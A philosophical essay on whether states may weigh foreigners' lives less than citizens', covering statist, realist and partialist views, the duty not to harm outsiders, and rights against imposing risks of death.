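A state that counts everyone equally will save the foreigners. One that minimizes weighted deaths will save the citizens only if w is below 0.1, which means that each citizen's special claim must be worth more than nine lives on top of her own. Lowering the foreigners' claims has the same effect here as raising the citizens', because the state is weighing lives against lives.

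Ronzoni and Valentini discuss an argument by Saladin Meckled-Garcia that no agent can secure equality across the whole world, so nobody can have a duty to do it. Whatever its merits, the argument does not apply to the flood, because the state can plainly save the 1,000.

Reciprocity gives the citizens a strong case. They have obeyed the law and paid taxes partly in return for protection from such dangers, so they, unlike the foreigners, could complain of unfairness if the state left them to drown. But Klosko does not say how this claim weighs against saving ten times as many lives. He notes that many scholars think rich countries owe the global poor only charity, and that even this includes ensuring their physical survival, which is all the foreigners in the flood are asking for.

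On Blake's account, the 100 can demand that their state treat them as it treats other citizens. If it always evacuates the capital when the river rises, it can't abandon a remote province. But this only compares citizens with one another. It doesn't show that the state should put the 100 before 1,000 foreigners, who have the same claim as human beings to the means of an autonomous life.

Nagel's view more easily permits the state to save its citizens, because failing to rescue foreigners does not obviously violate their prepolitical rights. According to Klosko, Nagel follows Rawls in holding that only natural duties of assistance apply outside the state, and Rawls limits the duty of mutual aid to cases where one can help "without excessive risk or loss to oneself". A state could plausibly call the deaths of 100 citizens an excessive loss. It would have much more trouble saying this about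 the cost of the safeguards, which would prevent 9,500 foreign deaths for $60 per citizen.

MacIntyre's patriot would presumably save the citizens. Miller's more modest nationalism also gives the state some reason to save them, but that reason can't be national survival, because the nation will survive whichever group the state saves. Scheffler's account provides a reason too, but two citizens who have never met have a much weaker relationship than a parent and child, and in this case that relationship would have to outweigh nine lives.

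Statists can therefore disagree about the flood. Several of their accounts give the state a reason to save its citizens, but none specifies how much more their lives should count. And a permission to save citizens over foreigners when lives are at stake on both sides does not cover letting foreigners die to save citizens money.

On Vernon's account, the 100 citizens have no priority, because their state did not expose them to the flood. If the state had zoned a flood plain for housing and encouraged them to move there, they would have a special claim to rescue. By the same reasoning, the foreigners would have a special claim if the water had come from the state's dam.

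## The realist view that states owe outsiders nothing

Strong political realists deny that foreigners have any claim to a state's help. They set w at 0, so a foreigner's death matters only if it affects citizens. By contrast, even a statist who would save 100 citizens from a flood before 1,000 foreigners usually accepts that the foreigners have some claim.

Three different claims can seem to support this view:

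- States in fact ignore foreigners' interests.
- Moral judgement does not apply between states, because they have no common authority over them.
- Officials act wrongly if they sacrifice the national interest for the sake of outsiders.

A historian can believe that states have always been selfish and still deplore it. Anyone who says that officials act wrongly is making a moral judgement about foreign policy, so a realist who also thinks morality doesn't apply beyond the border has to say that the officials wrong their own citizens.

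### What states actually do

*Political Realism in International Relations* (Korab-Karpowicz, 2026) describes realists as thinking that states are concerned with their own security, pursue their own national interests and struggle for power. This is mainly a claim about how states behave, so it doesn't show that they owe outsiders nothing.

The claim would matter more if states had no alternative, since it makes little sense to blame a government for what it could not avoid. In *The Political Ethics of International Relations*, Hoffmann (1988) attributes such an argument to Felix Oppenheim, who held that foreign policy is a search for the most effective means to unavoidable goals, and so involves rational choice but not moral principles. Hoffmann sides with Arnold Wolfers, who had argued many years earlier that governments always have choices, even about national security. The regulator deciding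 on safeguards clearly has a choice, since nothing forces a country to save $60 per citizen by leaving 9,500 foreigners to die.

### Hobbes and the missing authority

The idea that morality needs a common authority is often traced to Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, he imagines people living without a government. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and each may do what he thinks necessary to stay alive. States have no government above them either, so Hobbes gives every sovereign the same right to protect his people that a man without a government has to protect himself.

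Hobbes concludes that a sovereign may not punish an innocent subject but may inflict any evil on an innocent foreigner, provided that it benefits the commonwealth and breaks no earlier covenant. He reasons that all outsiders are enemies unless a covenant has ended that status, and that a state may make war on enemies it judges able to hurt it.

This reason fits a frontier war much better than a peacetime hazard. Suppose a government lets its companies develop a technology that may kill a great many Bolivians, who have neither the means nor the wish to attack it. A Hobbesian could answer that each state judges for itself who is dangerous. But a government that honestly judges Bolivia harmless can't use this answer, and one that fears Bolivia is no safer from it if it refuses to require safeguards on the technology. Either government would be refusing them to save money, with the Bolivians'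 deaths as a side effect.

Hobbes's wording is broad enough to cover this case, because he requires only that the harm benefit the commonwealth. If he meant any benefit, a state could poison a harmless country for profit. But then his argument would no longer depend on mutual fear, which made his conclusion seem reasonable.

Hobbes's exception for covenants may also protect most foreigners today, since nearly every state has joined the United Nations and signed many other treaties. He distrusted covenants that nobody can enforce, but states at peace rely on each other's promises every day.

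Hobbes says the law of nations is the same as the law of nature, and that it binds sovereigns in conscience even though no court enforces it. Its first rule is to seek peace wherever there is hope of it. He also says a crowded country that sends its poor to settle thinly populated lands must not let them exterminate the inhabitants.

A state that relies on Hobbes to deny that it has duties to foreigners also gives up its own claims against them. If it may expose them to lethal danger because there is no common authority, they may bomb its laboratories for the same reason.

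### Morgenthau's more qualified position

Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential realists of the twentieth century, didn't hold that states owe outsiders nothing. In *Six Principles of Political Realism*, Morgenthau (1978) says that individuals and states must judge political action by universal moral principles, filtered through "the concrete circumstances of time and place". He argues that a man may sacrifice himself for justice, but a government has no right to sacrifice the people in its care. He calls national survival a moral principle too, and considers prudence, the weighing of consequences, the supreme virtue in politics.

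A government can follow all of this advice and still give foreigners considerable weight. Morgenthau's warning applies when protecting outsiders would endanger the nation, and a safety rule that costs each citizen $60 doesn't endanger it. He also thought that seeing every country, including their own, as pursuing its interests would help governments respect the interests of others.

Morgenthau's account of war is even further from giving foreign lives no weight (a w of 0). *When Did the Killing of Civilians in War Become Illegal?*, an excerpt from his textbook, explains that people once thought belligerents were free to kill anyone on the other side. Since the Thirty Years' War, he writes, the prevailing view has been that armies have a moral and legal duty not to kill civilians purposely, and to do their utmost to avoid killing them incidentally. It would be strange if a state had to take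 such care with enemy civilians but could ignore those of a country it was at peace with.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism counts Morgenthau among the classical realists, who criticise abstract moralising but, unlike radical realists, accept that people can judge foreign policy morally. Hoffmann complains that some realists reject morality openly and then rely on it covertly. He thinks Morgenthau was too confident that a correctly defined national interest would be moral, since this assumes statesmen who need not worry much about nationalist passions. He also objects that Morgenthau did not make clear enough how far a nation's interest depends on its values. These are fair criticisms of Morgenthau, but they do not help the strong realist, who needs a reason to exclude morality from foreign policy altogether.

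### The argument from agency

The American diplomat George Kennan (1985) suggests a reason for this view in *Morality and Foreign Policy*, where he writes that "Government is an agent, not a principal", meaning that it acts for others and not for itself. He holds that its primary obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, which he lists as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. He compares a government to an attorney acting for a client or a doctor treating a patient.

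A strong realist can turn this into an argument for a w of 0:

1. An official is an agent.
2. An agent must serve the interests of her principal.
3. An official's principal is the nation.
4. So in her official decisions, foreigners count only as means to the nation's interests.

The agency argument doesn't imply that foreigners are worth less than citizens. Hoffmann objects that Max Weber had the German statesman pursue German interests without limit, although nothing in Weber's philosophy made German goals better than anyone else's. On the agency argument, the statesman need not think German goals are better, just as a lawyer need not believe that her client is a better person than the man he is suing.

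But agents may serve their principals only within limits. A lawyer may not have a hostile witness killed, however much it would help her client, and a doctor may not take a kidney from one patient without consent to save another. The client has no right to kill the witness, so he cannot give that right to his lawyer. More generally, an agent may not do for a principal what the principal may not do. If no Norwegian may expose a Bolivian to a serious risk of death to save $60, five million Norwegians cannot make it permissible by electing a government to do it for them.

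A realist could reply that governments do many things that private citizens may not, such as collecting taxes and imprisoning people. But governments usually justify these powers by their relation to the people subject to them, who vote, receive protection or at least live under the same laws. The Bolivian has no such relation to Norway. Hobbes doesn't justify an extra power over foreigners either, since he gives a sovereign only the right of self-protection that any individual would have without a government.

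This limit matters most when a government harms people. If each Norwegian may decline to rescue distant strangers, their government may be entitled to decline on their behalf, so the agency argument could justify a w of 0 for foreign aid. Whether it could also justify refusing to regulate a dangerous company depends on whether permitting the danger is more like harming people or failing to help them.

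The principal may also want its agent to spare foreigners. If a client tells his lawyer to settle generously because he doesn't want to ruin his opponent, she should do so. Kennan tries to block this by distinguishing the nation's interests from the "moral impulses" of some of its members. He worries, reasonably, about small lobbies that get the government to act on their sympathies and hatreds abroad. But if most citizens want their government not to endanger foreigners, an agent that ignores them is a poor agent. (The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith has a separate argument, based on how democratic institutions work, for doubting that governments can do much for outsiders.)

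One can also dispute that an official acts for the nation alone. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, note that jurists have for centuries explained public authority by comparing it to trusteeship, agency and guardianship. Megret reviews a theory of international law in this tradition, which holds that states also owe fiduciary duties to humanity at large. Megret calls this claim radical, and a strong realist would reject it. But comparing officials to agents or trustees doesn't by itself settle whom they serve.

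Kennan does not go so far as to conclude that foreigners count only as means. His main target was American governments that lecture other countries about their internal affairs. "Without the power to compel change, there is no responsibility for its absence", he writes. This excuses Americans from reforming South Africa's police, but it does not excuse a government from controlling companies in its own territory. Kennan says that moral principle does apply to America's own conduct, where power and responsibility go together. He thinks some of the strongest moral requirements are prohibitions, like most of the Ten Commandments. He also says that a government loses its immunity from moral reproach if it treats its own security needs as legitimate but denies that legitimacy to the needs of other countries.

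### What a government with a w of 0 should still do

A government that gives foreigners no weight may still have selfish reasons to protect them. In the regulator example, the safeguards cost $15 billion more than they are worth to the country's own citizens, so the government should require them if protecting foreigners would benefit the country by at least $15 billion in other ways.

One way is by avoiding the aftermath of a catastrophe, in which foreign governments might retaliate, allies might leave and trade might collapse. Because the safeguards lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the aftermath would have to cost the country $1.5 trillion for this benefit to be worth $15 billion in expectation. That is about 5 percent of annual American economic output, a large but not absurd loss after an accident that killed 950,000 foreigners.

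Other governments can ban the country's products, withhold intelligence or sabotage its laboratories as soon as they learn of the danger, even before an accident. If the safeguards would certainly prevent $15 billion in losses from such actions, they would be worth requiring even if the catastrophe never happened.

The same government should also care a great deal about any catastrophe that would kill its own people along with everyone else. Kennan thought his age faced two such dangers, war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. He argued that national interest alone justified making their prevention a priority. He wrote that the worst the Soviet Union could do to America, short of nuclear war, would be a far smaller tragedy than these. By the same reasoning, a selfish government should not accept a large risk of killing its own citizens for a modest lead over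 a rival, though it may think the rival would create the danger anyway.

These reasons protect some foreigners much better than others. A selfish government has to worry about China, which has nuclear missiles, and about allies whose help it needs, but it has little to fear from Bolivia. It also has less reason to be careful if nobody could trace the disaster back to it. If a million foreigners would die with no effect on its own citizens, a government with a w of 0 would not spend a dollar to save them.

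Kennan would not have accepted that, because he thought people had a moral duty, as well as a selfish reason, to avert the two dangers. He saw "an element of sacrilege" in risking the human world for one generation's comforts and rivalries.

### The provincialism ratio

Selfish governments can have good reasons to protect foreigners, so it is hard to tell from a government's behaviour whether it cares about them. An online discussion of America's "provincialism ratio" shows the difficulty. The ratio is the number of foreign lives the government treats as equal to one American life, so a ratio of ten to one means a w of 0.1.

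One participant thought that looking for such a ratio gave the government too much credit. He argued that the army tries to avoid killing civilians only because it loses support at home and abroad when they die, and that foreign aid goes to politically useful countries rather than the poorest ones. He predicted that anyone who calculated the ratio from past decisions would get wildly inconsistent results, because officials respond to how deaths will look, not how many there are.

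The ratio's proponent agreed that the ratio had varied but denied that concern for foreigners was entirely instrumental. He argued that an elected government represents its voters, who place some value on foreign lives. He hoped that a president who had no qualms about wiping out a nation for strategic advantage would lose the next election. He accepted that the government does less to prevent deaths that are unlikely to be discovered, but considered this a failure of democracy.

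Spending is a poor guide to the ratio w, as another participant's example shows. Suppose that saving a life costs $10,000 in one country and $100,000 in another, and that a government values lives in the cheaper country at a twentieth of lives in the other. Each dollar saves ten times as many people in the cheaper country, so the government should value a dollar of health spending there half as much. Someone who inferred w from the relative value of the dollars would get 0.5 instead of 0.05.

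Hidden deaths are better evidence, because officials who take less care when nobody will find out probably don't care much about foreigners for their own sake. But publicity can restrain officials only if someone objects to the deaths. If foreign governments object, the restraint is consistent with giving foreign lives no weight (w = 0). If the officials' own voters object, the nation gives foreigners some weight, and officials who hide the deaths are failing the nation they claim to serve.

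## Whether statists must accept a duty not to kill foreigners

Most statists think Norway may build hospitals for Norwegians even though Bolivians need them more. It does not follow that Norway may poison Bolivians. Declining to build a hospital is a failure to aid, whereas poisoning people harms them, and the reasons for putting compatriots first may apply only to aid. This suggests an argument against statists who think a state may ignore the dangers it creates abroad:

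1. Duties not to harm people do not depend on sharing institutions with them.
2. Statist arguments limit only duties that do depend on shared institutions.
3. Exposing outsiders to a serious risk of death falls under the duty not to harm.
4. So statists must accept a duty not to expose outsiders to a serious risk of death.

The argument can't persuade a strong realist, because it starts from beliefs that most statists hold but strong realists reject. Premise 3 depends on whether a risk can wrong people it never injures, and on whether a state harms foreigners when it merely permits a company to endanger them. Premises 1 and 2 don't depend on either question, so they can be tested with a case in which a state kills foreigners itself, for instance with fallout from its own weapons tests.

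### What statists say about harm

Thomas Nagel confines egalitarian justice to people who share a state, but he extends the duty not to harm to foreigners. In a passage quoted in Mises Daily's *Thomas Nagel*, he writes that rights such as bodily inviolability, if they exist, "set universal and prepolitical limits to the legitimate use of power". He thinks a state may demand that others leave it alone only if it does not harm them. He also thinks people may not kill an innocent person, even to save their own lives.

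Nagel notes that people need international institutions to fulfill a duty to rescue the desperate all over the world, but not to fulfill a duty to refrain from violating anyone's rights. Norway, for example, would need other governments to help it end world hunger, but it could refrain from poisoning Bolivians on its own.

In *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, a critique of Nagel, Mráz (2010) places him closer to John Locke than to Hobbes on this point. On Mráz's reading, Nagel thinks people would have rights to bodily integrity, free expression and freedom of religion even without a state, and that they have a duty to form states partly to secure such rights. It would be odd if founding a state to protect themselves from violence gave people permission to inflict it on everyone outside.

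John Rawls says in *A Theory of Justice* that natural duties, including the duty not to injure others, hold between people whether or not they share institutions. His later book *The Law of Peoples* is less explicit about this duty. It requires peoples to keep treaties, fight only in self-defence, respect human rights and help societies too poor to govern themselves decently, but it has no rule about killing foreigners by accident in peacetime. It also treats peoples, rather than individuals, as the parties to international morality. On that view, fallout over La Paz might wrong Bolivia rather than each Bolivian, and Bolivia's government could perhaps accept payment for it. The natural duty not to injure is owed to each person, so such a deal would be harder to justify under it.

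Michael Blake's own argument about coercion and autonomy depends on premise 1. His argument makes sense only if people have a claim to autonomy before the state gives them anything, and foreigners have that claim too. Killing someone ends her autonomy altogether, so it should need at least as much justification as taxing her.

David Miller defends special obligations among members of a nation, but he accepts that states may not violate anyone's human rights and must often help protect those rights. He finds it easier to justify favoring compatriots when a state is choosing whom to protect from other people than when the state itself would violate someone's rights.

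Views that require even less aid to foreigners also include negative duties. Davis (2023) argues that affluent people have no duty to aid others unless they have voluntarily taken one on, but still accepts negative moral requirements. Rajczi (2016), in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, examines the view that people have few or no positive duties to the foreign poor, and says it "certainly countenances negative duties not to harm."

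In his 1981 essay *Exporting Hazards*, Henry Shue made a similar argument about firms that cut costs by moving dangerous production to poor countries and dropping the protections that workers had at home. One can condemn such firms for injuring people without believing that the firms owe the poor any aid. The firms could at least reply that they gave the workers jobs, whereas a state whose fallout drifts over Bolivia has given the Bolivians nothing.

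### Why the duty does not come from sharing a state

Statists could all be mistaken about this, so their agreement doesn't prove premise 1. But few of them would accept what follows from the alternative. If the duty not to kill a man came from sharing a state with him, his government could end the duty by cancelling his citizenship and driving him across the border, then shoot him from its own side without breaching it. Most people would think the government wronged him both by expelling him and by shooting him.

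Premise 1 is probably too broad as stated. According to Mises Daily, Nagel thinks that property rests largely on convention. Whether Norway harms foreigners by claiming part of the seabed may therefore depend on what rules the countries share. The same is true of many economic losses, since a company that takes a rival's customers makes the rival worse off without wronging it. But a person has a claim against being poisoned even without a property law or trade agreement. The argument requires only this narrower premise about death and serious injury.

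### What statist arguments leave in place

Premise 2 fits most statist arguments because they explain why citizens have extra duties to each other, and acquiring extra duties does not cancel the duties people already had. Members of a tennis club owe each other, but not outsiders, a turn on the courts, and they still may not burgle outsiders' houses.

Nagel explicitly makes this exception, requiring a state's policies to respect foreigners' human rights. A government that kills several thousand foreigners with fallout violates this requirement.

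A special duty to fellow citizens can still compete with a general duty to everyone. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan describes common-sense morality as having an impartial core, which gives everyone duties to everyone else, and special relations, which supplement those duties with further reasons. He says reasons from these two sources compete for people's attention, time and resources. A finance minister might therefore claim that justice at home requires her to spend $20 billion on schools, leaving nothing to make the weapons tests safe.

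A country's special duty to its own citizens probably does not permit it to kill foreigners for their benefit. A father has a special duty to educate his children, but he may not raise the fees by charging a factory to dump its waste in his neighbour's well. His duty to his children covers only how he uses what is his, and his neighbour's health is not his to use. Similarly, a country has to meet the cost of not killing people before it works out how much it has left for schools.

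### Goodin's rivers, fumes and reactors

If citizenship simply made all our duties stronger, a state would owe its citizens more help than foreigners and also more protection from harm. Goodin noticed that the second half is often false. He used established principles of law as a rough guide to what people think is morally permissible, and found several ways in which a state had to treat foreigners better than its own citizens:

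- It could dam or divert a river inside its territory to the disadvantage of citizens downstream, but it could not do this to foreigners when the river crossed a border.
- It could let factories emit fumes that damaged its citizens' health or property, but it could not let the same fumes damage people in the next country.
- It could cap what manufacturers had to pay citizens for the damage they did, but the cap did not limit what foreigners could recover for damage across the border.

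His example of a cap is the Price-Anderson Act, which at the time limited the liability of American nuclear operators to $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, Goodin says, international law would not have accepted that limit in setting damages for Canadians. Canadians could have claimed for all their losses, while Americans downwind of the reactor might have recovered only a small part of theirs.

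Another of Goodin's examples concerns death more directly. A state may conscript its citizens, even those living abroad, and send them into battle. It generally may not conscript foreigners, although the United States has drafted some who live there permanently. For burdens of this kind, a state must therefore act almost as if w were above 1.

These rules are weaker evidence about morality than they seem. Governments developed them partly to protect themselves from one another, so a sceptic could see them as a bargain between states. Goodin chose customary law because it expresses what many people have come to accept over a long time, which makes it better evidence than a treaty a few diplomats drafted in a hurry. But a custom can last for centuries because it is convenient, so its long acceptance may not show that people think it morally right.

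### Burdens that citizens share

A statist can explain the pattern by treating a country as a scheme in which people accept burdens in return for benefits. Suppose Norway floods a valley to generate electricity. The farmers who lose their land also use the electricity and the roads it pays for, they can vote against the government, and the next dam may flood someone else's valley. On this view, they have agreed to such losses, or at least have no complaint about them, because they gain more from the scheme than they lose. A Swede whose fields dry up because of the dam has no part in the scheme, so Norway cannot justify her loss as her share of its burdens.

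Goodin thinks the mutual-benefit account works well for taxes and conscription but needs a good deal of elaboration to cover poisoned air. He also objects that countries do not base membership on contribution. Guest workers may labour for decades in a country that denies them full membership. If membership were based on mutual benefit, their contribution should be enough to qualify them.

The consent is also mostly imaginary, since hardly anyone has agreed to live under a particular state. People who accept taxes and the occasional dam have not accepted a 1 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe. Sharing a scheme can explain why a government may impose some ordinary losses on citizens but not on foreigners, though it doesn't show that the government may expose even its own citizens to that risk.

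Goodin's assigned responsibility model also explains why a state must not harm foreigners. If Norway injures Bolivians, it harms people whom Bolivia is responsible for protecting, and Bolivia may demand redress on their behalf. A statist can therefore reject the idea of a mutual-benefit scheme and still accept a duty not to harm outsiders.

### Partiality and killing in war

Some people believe that partiality weakens the duty not to harm as well as the duty to aid, and their best examples come from war. Suppose an army has to clear gunmen from a foreign town. It can shell the town, which will kill 20 civilians but cost no soldiers' lives, or go from house to house, which will kill no civilians but lose five soldiers.

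In 2005 Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing about Israel's fight against terrorism, argued that a state should put its soldiers' lives before those of foreign civilians outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that soldiers should take as much care with foreign civilians as with civilians of their own country. Walzer also thinks a community may favour its members when deciding whom to admit, and he evidently sees no conflict between the two views.

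In a 2013 article on killing in war, the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that people's duties to protect those they love can sometimes override the right to life of some of the people they must kill to win. He denied that this would permit intentionally killing civilians.

If Kasher and Yadlin are right, a statist can accept a duty not to kill foreigners and still say that special obligations sometimes outweigh it. But the soldiers in the town would die if the army did not shell it. As in the flood example, the priority given to citizens' lives does not extend to saving them money, so it would not excuse a government for testing its weapons carelessly because that was cheaper.

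It is also easy to overestimate how much partiality justifies. A father driving his dying daughter to hospital may go somewhat faster than is safe for pedestrians, mainly because a life is at stake. An ambulance driver may do the same for a child she has never met, so the father's special obligation to his daughter is not the main reason he may endanger others. Neither driver may run over a pedestrian to get there in time.

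McMahan rightly calls it "implausibly extreme" to hold that nothing limits what people may do to outsiders for the sake of their own nation, but many less extreme views remain. A partialist could hold, for example, that the state may kill one foreigner to save two citizens but not to save one. The argument from premises 1 and 2 cannot refute this view, because it shows that the duty not to kill applies to foreigners without showing how strong the duty is.

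### When ordinary life harms people

The distinction between harming and failing to aid is clear when someone pushes a child into a pond. Lichtenberg argues that it has become much less clear in a global economy. Burning petrol contributes to climate change, a phone may contain coltan that helps to fund a war in the Congo, and a rug may have been made by eight-year-olds. She calls such effects "New Harms". No one person's act is enough to cause them, and it is hard for people to find out what they are contributing to or to stop contributing.

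Lichtenberg thinks people accepted strict duties not to harm partly because such duties seemed easy to keep. Most of us refrain from murder and robbery without effort. But if avoiding harm means investigating everything we buy, it could intrude on our lives as much as a demanding duty to help the poor. That would weaken Nagel's defense of the basic duties to outsiders, which he justifies partly because they protect vital interests while placing a much smaller burden on everyone else.

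A state is in a very different position from an individual consumer. Lichtenberg distinguishes activities that do damage only because many people engage in them, such as burning fuel, from acts that are wrong in themselves, such as buying stolen goods. A traveller who gives up flying may make no detectable difference to the climate, but a government that stops its own weapons tests prevents all the deaths that further tests would have caused. It also doesn't have to trace a supply chain to find out who is responsible.

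Thomas Pogge's work puts pressure on the distinction from another direction. He avoids relying on duties to aid and argues that rich countries are violating the duty not to harm. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, sets out his three reasons:

- Today's extreme inequality grew out of conquest, slavery and other grave wrongs.
- The rich exclude the poor from a proportional share of the world's natural resources and give them nothing equivalent in return.
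- Rich countries impose unjust international rules. These let anyone who seizes power sell the country's resources and borrow in its name, which encourages coups and leaves the population with the debts.

If Pogge is right, a statist who accepts only duties not to harm may still have to accept many of the reforms that cosmopolitans want. Statists might then want to narrow the duty. Pogge's critics offer several ways to do so, but none would permit a state to kill foreigners with fallout.

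Steinhoff's main objection is that Pogge moves too quickly from what governments do to what their citizens do. A football team can break the rule against fielding too many players, though no single player can. Steinhoff also imagines Angela, a local strongwoman who collects taxes and provides schools and protection in return. She spends some of the money on a hundred henchmen, who help her push a rock onto a boarding house full of poor people. Angela and the henchmen are guilty of murder or manslaughter, but Steinhoff thinks the taxpayers are guilty of nothing, even though they foresaw what she would do.

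This may clear ordinary Norwegians, but a government that kills foreigners is in Angela's position. Steinhoff grants for the sake of argument that rich states violate duties to the poor, so his objection doesn't defend those states. Nagel is somewhat harder on citizens, accepting that members of a society may have to help repair the harm it has done even if they did not personally cause any of it.

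Another of Pogge's examples shows why a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to a second culprit. Two factories release chemicals into a river that would do little damage separately but do a great deal when mixed. Pogge says each owner who knows about the other is responsible for all the damage that would disappear if he alone stopped, which is most of it. Steinhoff replies that this can't implicate the average citizen, whose contribution to world poverty is close to zero. That reply would not excuse one of two governments whose activities were together killing people.

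*Rigorist cosmopolitanism* (2013) objects to Pogge's focus on global institutions. It argues that particular societies owe negative duties to one another, so each must stop harming particular others even if no one reforms the international system. This version of the duty fits the fallout case well because the testing state and the people it kills are easy to identify.

A stricter critic could count an act as harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. Lichtenberg mentions a more extreme version, in which people are responsible for making the world worse than it would have been if they had never been born. Many of Pogge's examples may fail this test, because it is hard to say whether Bolivians would be richer if Norway had never existed. Fallout clearly passes, since its victims would not have died from the tests if the testing state had never existed.

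### Which statists could refuse

Nagel, Blake and Rawls cannot reject a duty not to kill foreigners without giving up part of their own theories. Those who appeal to reciprocity, such as Sangiovanni and Klosko, have no reason to reject it. They use the joint production of public goods to explain redistribution, but the duty not to poison someone doesn't depend on whether he helps pay for a police force. Miller accepts the duty when he accepts that states must respect everyone's human rights. Richard Vernon goes further than any of them, since he traces citizens' special obligations to the dangers they create for each other. If creating a danger creates obligations, a state should acquire new obligations to the foreigners it endangers.

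Alasdair MacIntyre's patriot could refuse this duty by rejecting premise 1. If morality exists only as the rules of a particular community, a community whose rules ignore outsiders may have no duty to spare them. Like a state that relies on Hobbes, he would have no moral complaint if others killed his own people on the same grounds. His argument also works only if his community's rules permit killing outsiders, and most people's communities do not permit it. Norwegians, for example, mostly learn that they may not poison strangers.

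The partialist has a better position, because she can consistently accept that killing foreigners is wrong and hold that a large enough benefit to compatriots sometimes justifies it. But she has to say how large the benefit must be. If the state would inflict the 9,500 foreign deaths in the regulator example, she could refuse the safeguards only by counting each citizen's life as worth more than six foreign lives.

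## When exposing people to a risk wrongs them

Premise 3 of the argument against statists is that exposing outsiders to a serious risk of death falls under the duty not to harm. A statist may doubt this, because the risked harm often doesn't occur. If a state runs a dangerous project and nobody dies, it is not obvious that the state has harmed anyone.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, but the gunman still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state may punish him, and no amount of enjoyment would justify what he did. Some philosophers, including John Oberdiek, think such a risk wrongs the victim even without injury because it diminishes the victim's autonomy, which is itself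 a harm. Others think it wrongs the victim because people have a separate right not to be put at risk.

### The problem of paralysis

Almost everything people do puts someone else at risk. A driver may hit a pedestrian, an airliner may fall on a house, and someone making toast may start a fire that kills a neighbour. If imposing any risk of this kind violated a right that nobody may ever override, almost no action would be permissible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if only certain death violated rights, people would be free to play Russian roulette on strangers.

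In 1974, Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates rights. He considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them and requiring those who commit them to compensate their victims. According to a research project at Stockholm University, neither solution is entirely satisfactory.

David McCarthy accepts that imposing even a tiny risk on someone infringes a right, but argues that people may infringe rights for good enough reasons. For example, a dying man may take a stranger's medicine without asking. Smith replies that people who impose a risk on others by making toast usually do so only for a small pleasure, and that a right is hardly a right if so minor a reason can override it.

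McCarthy also suggests that playing Russian roulette on someone is worse than making toast because the gunman intends to impose a risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on a stranger because someone has offered him toast for doing it. He wants only the toast, but that barely improves his conduct. By the same reasoning, a company that endangers people only to make money can't excuse itself by saying it never wanted to endanger them.

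### One project in four versions

Suppose a project gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. In expectation it kills 8 million people, but it could do so in very different ways:

| Version | Who dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gene | The 8 million people who carry a gene that nobody can detect | 8 million |
| Lottery | Exactly 8 million people, picked at random once the project starts | 8 million |
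| Separate risks | Close to 8 million people, since each person's risk is independent | 8 million |
| Shared fate | Everyone, with a chance of 1 in 1,000; otherwise nobody | 8 million |

The versions follow four cases in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021), where 40 million Californians each face a 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the risks are separate, there is a 37 percent chance that no Californian dies. In the larger project, the number of deaths from separate risks would almost certainly be within 10,000 of 8 million. Separate risks therefore hardly differ from the lottery at this scale, whereas shared fate would most likely kill nobody.

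### Probability thresholds

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that, to avoid paralysis, we must hold that only risks above some threshold violate rights. If the threshold were 1 in 500,000, which Smith uses as an illustration, all four versions of the project would violate everyone's rights. If it were 1 in 100, no version would violate anyone's rights, including the versions that are sure to kill about 8 million people.

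Nozick thought it would be hard to defend a minimum probability below which imposing a risk of harm violates no one's rights. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. If they set no minimum size for certain harms, they need some reason to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

A threshold for each person's risk also makes it too easy to excuse a danger by spreading it across many people. In McCarthy's example, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving his one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury, or in a river, giving each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold falls between these two risks, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63 percent chance of injuring someone.

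The regulator example has the same structure. A 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills 950,000 foreigners gives each foreigner about a 1 in 400,000 chance of death, and the safeguards would halve that to about 1 in 800,000. If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, refusing the safeguards would violate the rights of billions of people, but if it is 1 in 300,000, refusing them would violate nobody's. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the paralysis problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

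Smith tries to keep a threshold by measuring something other than probability. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks whose bad outcome would be normal, meaning that it would need no special explanation. A death in Russian roulette is normal in this sense, however many empty revolvers the gunman had to choose from. A death caused by a neighbour making toast is not, because people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. In the lottery version, each person's death would be normal, so the project violates everyone's rights. Shared fate is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether disaster would take some unusual failure. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone doesn't seem much more acceptable just because the disaster would be surprising. Smith allows that people might also have a right against high probabilities, which would cover this case but bring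 back the problem of choosing a number.

### Expected deaths

Weighing every risk against its benefits avoids the need to choose a threshold. At $10 million for each expected death, the project costs $80 trillion in all four versions, and it may go ahead if its benefits are larger. A regulator with a w of 1 would decide this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk objects that this method rules out a common kind of caution. Someone may prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, even though the second has half the expected deaths. Similarly, a government might reasonably fear shared fate more than the lottery, because humanity could recover from losing 8 million people.

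Counting future people would also make shared fate much worse than the lottery. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all those lives is an expected loss of 10 trillion lives. Häggström thinks this argument has some merit but considers it an impractical detour when everyone now alive is in danger.

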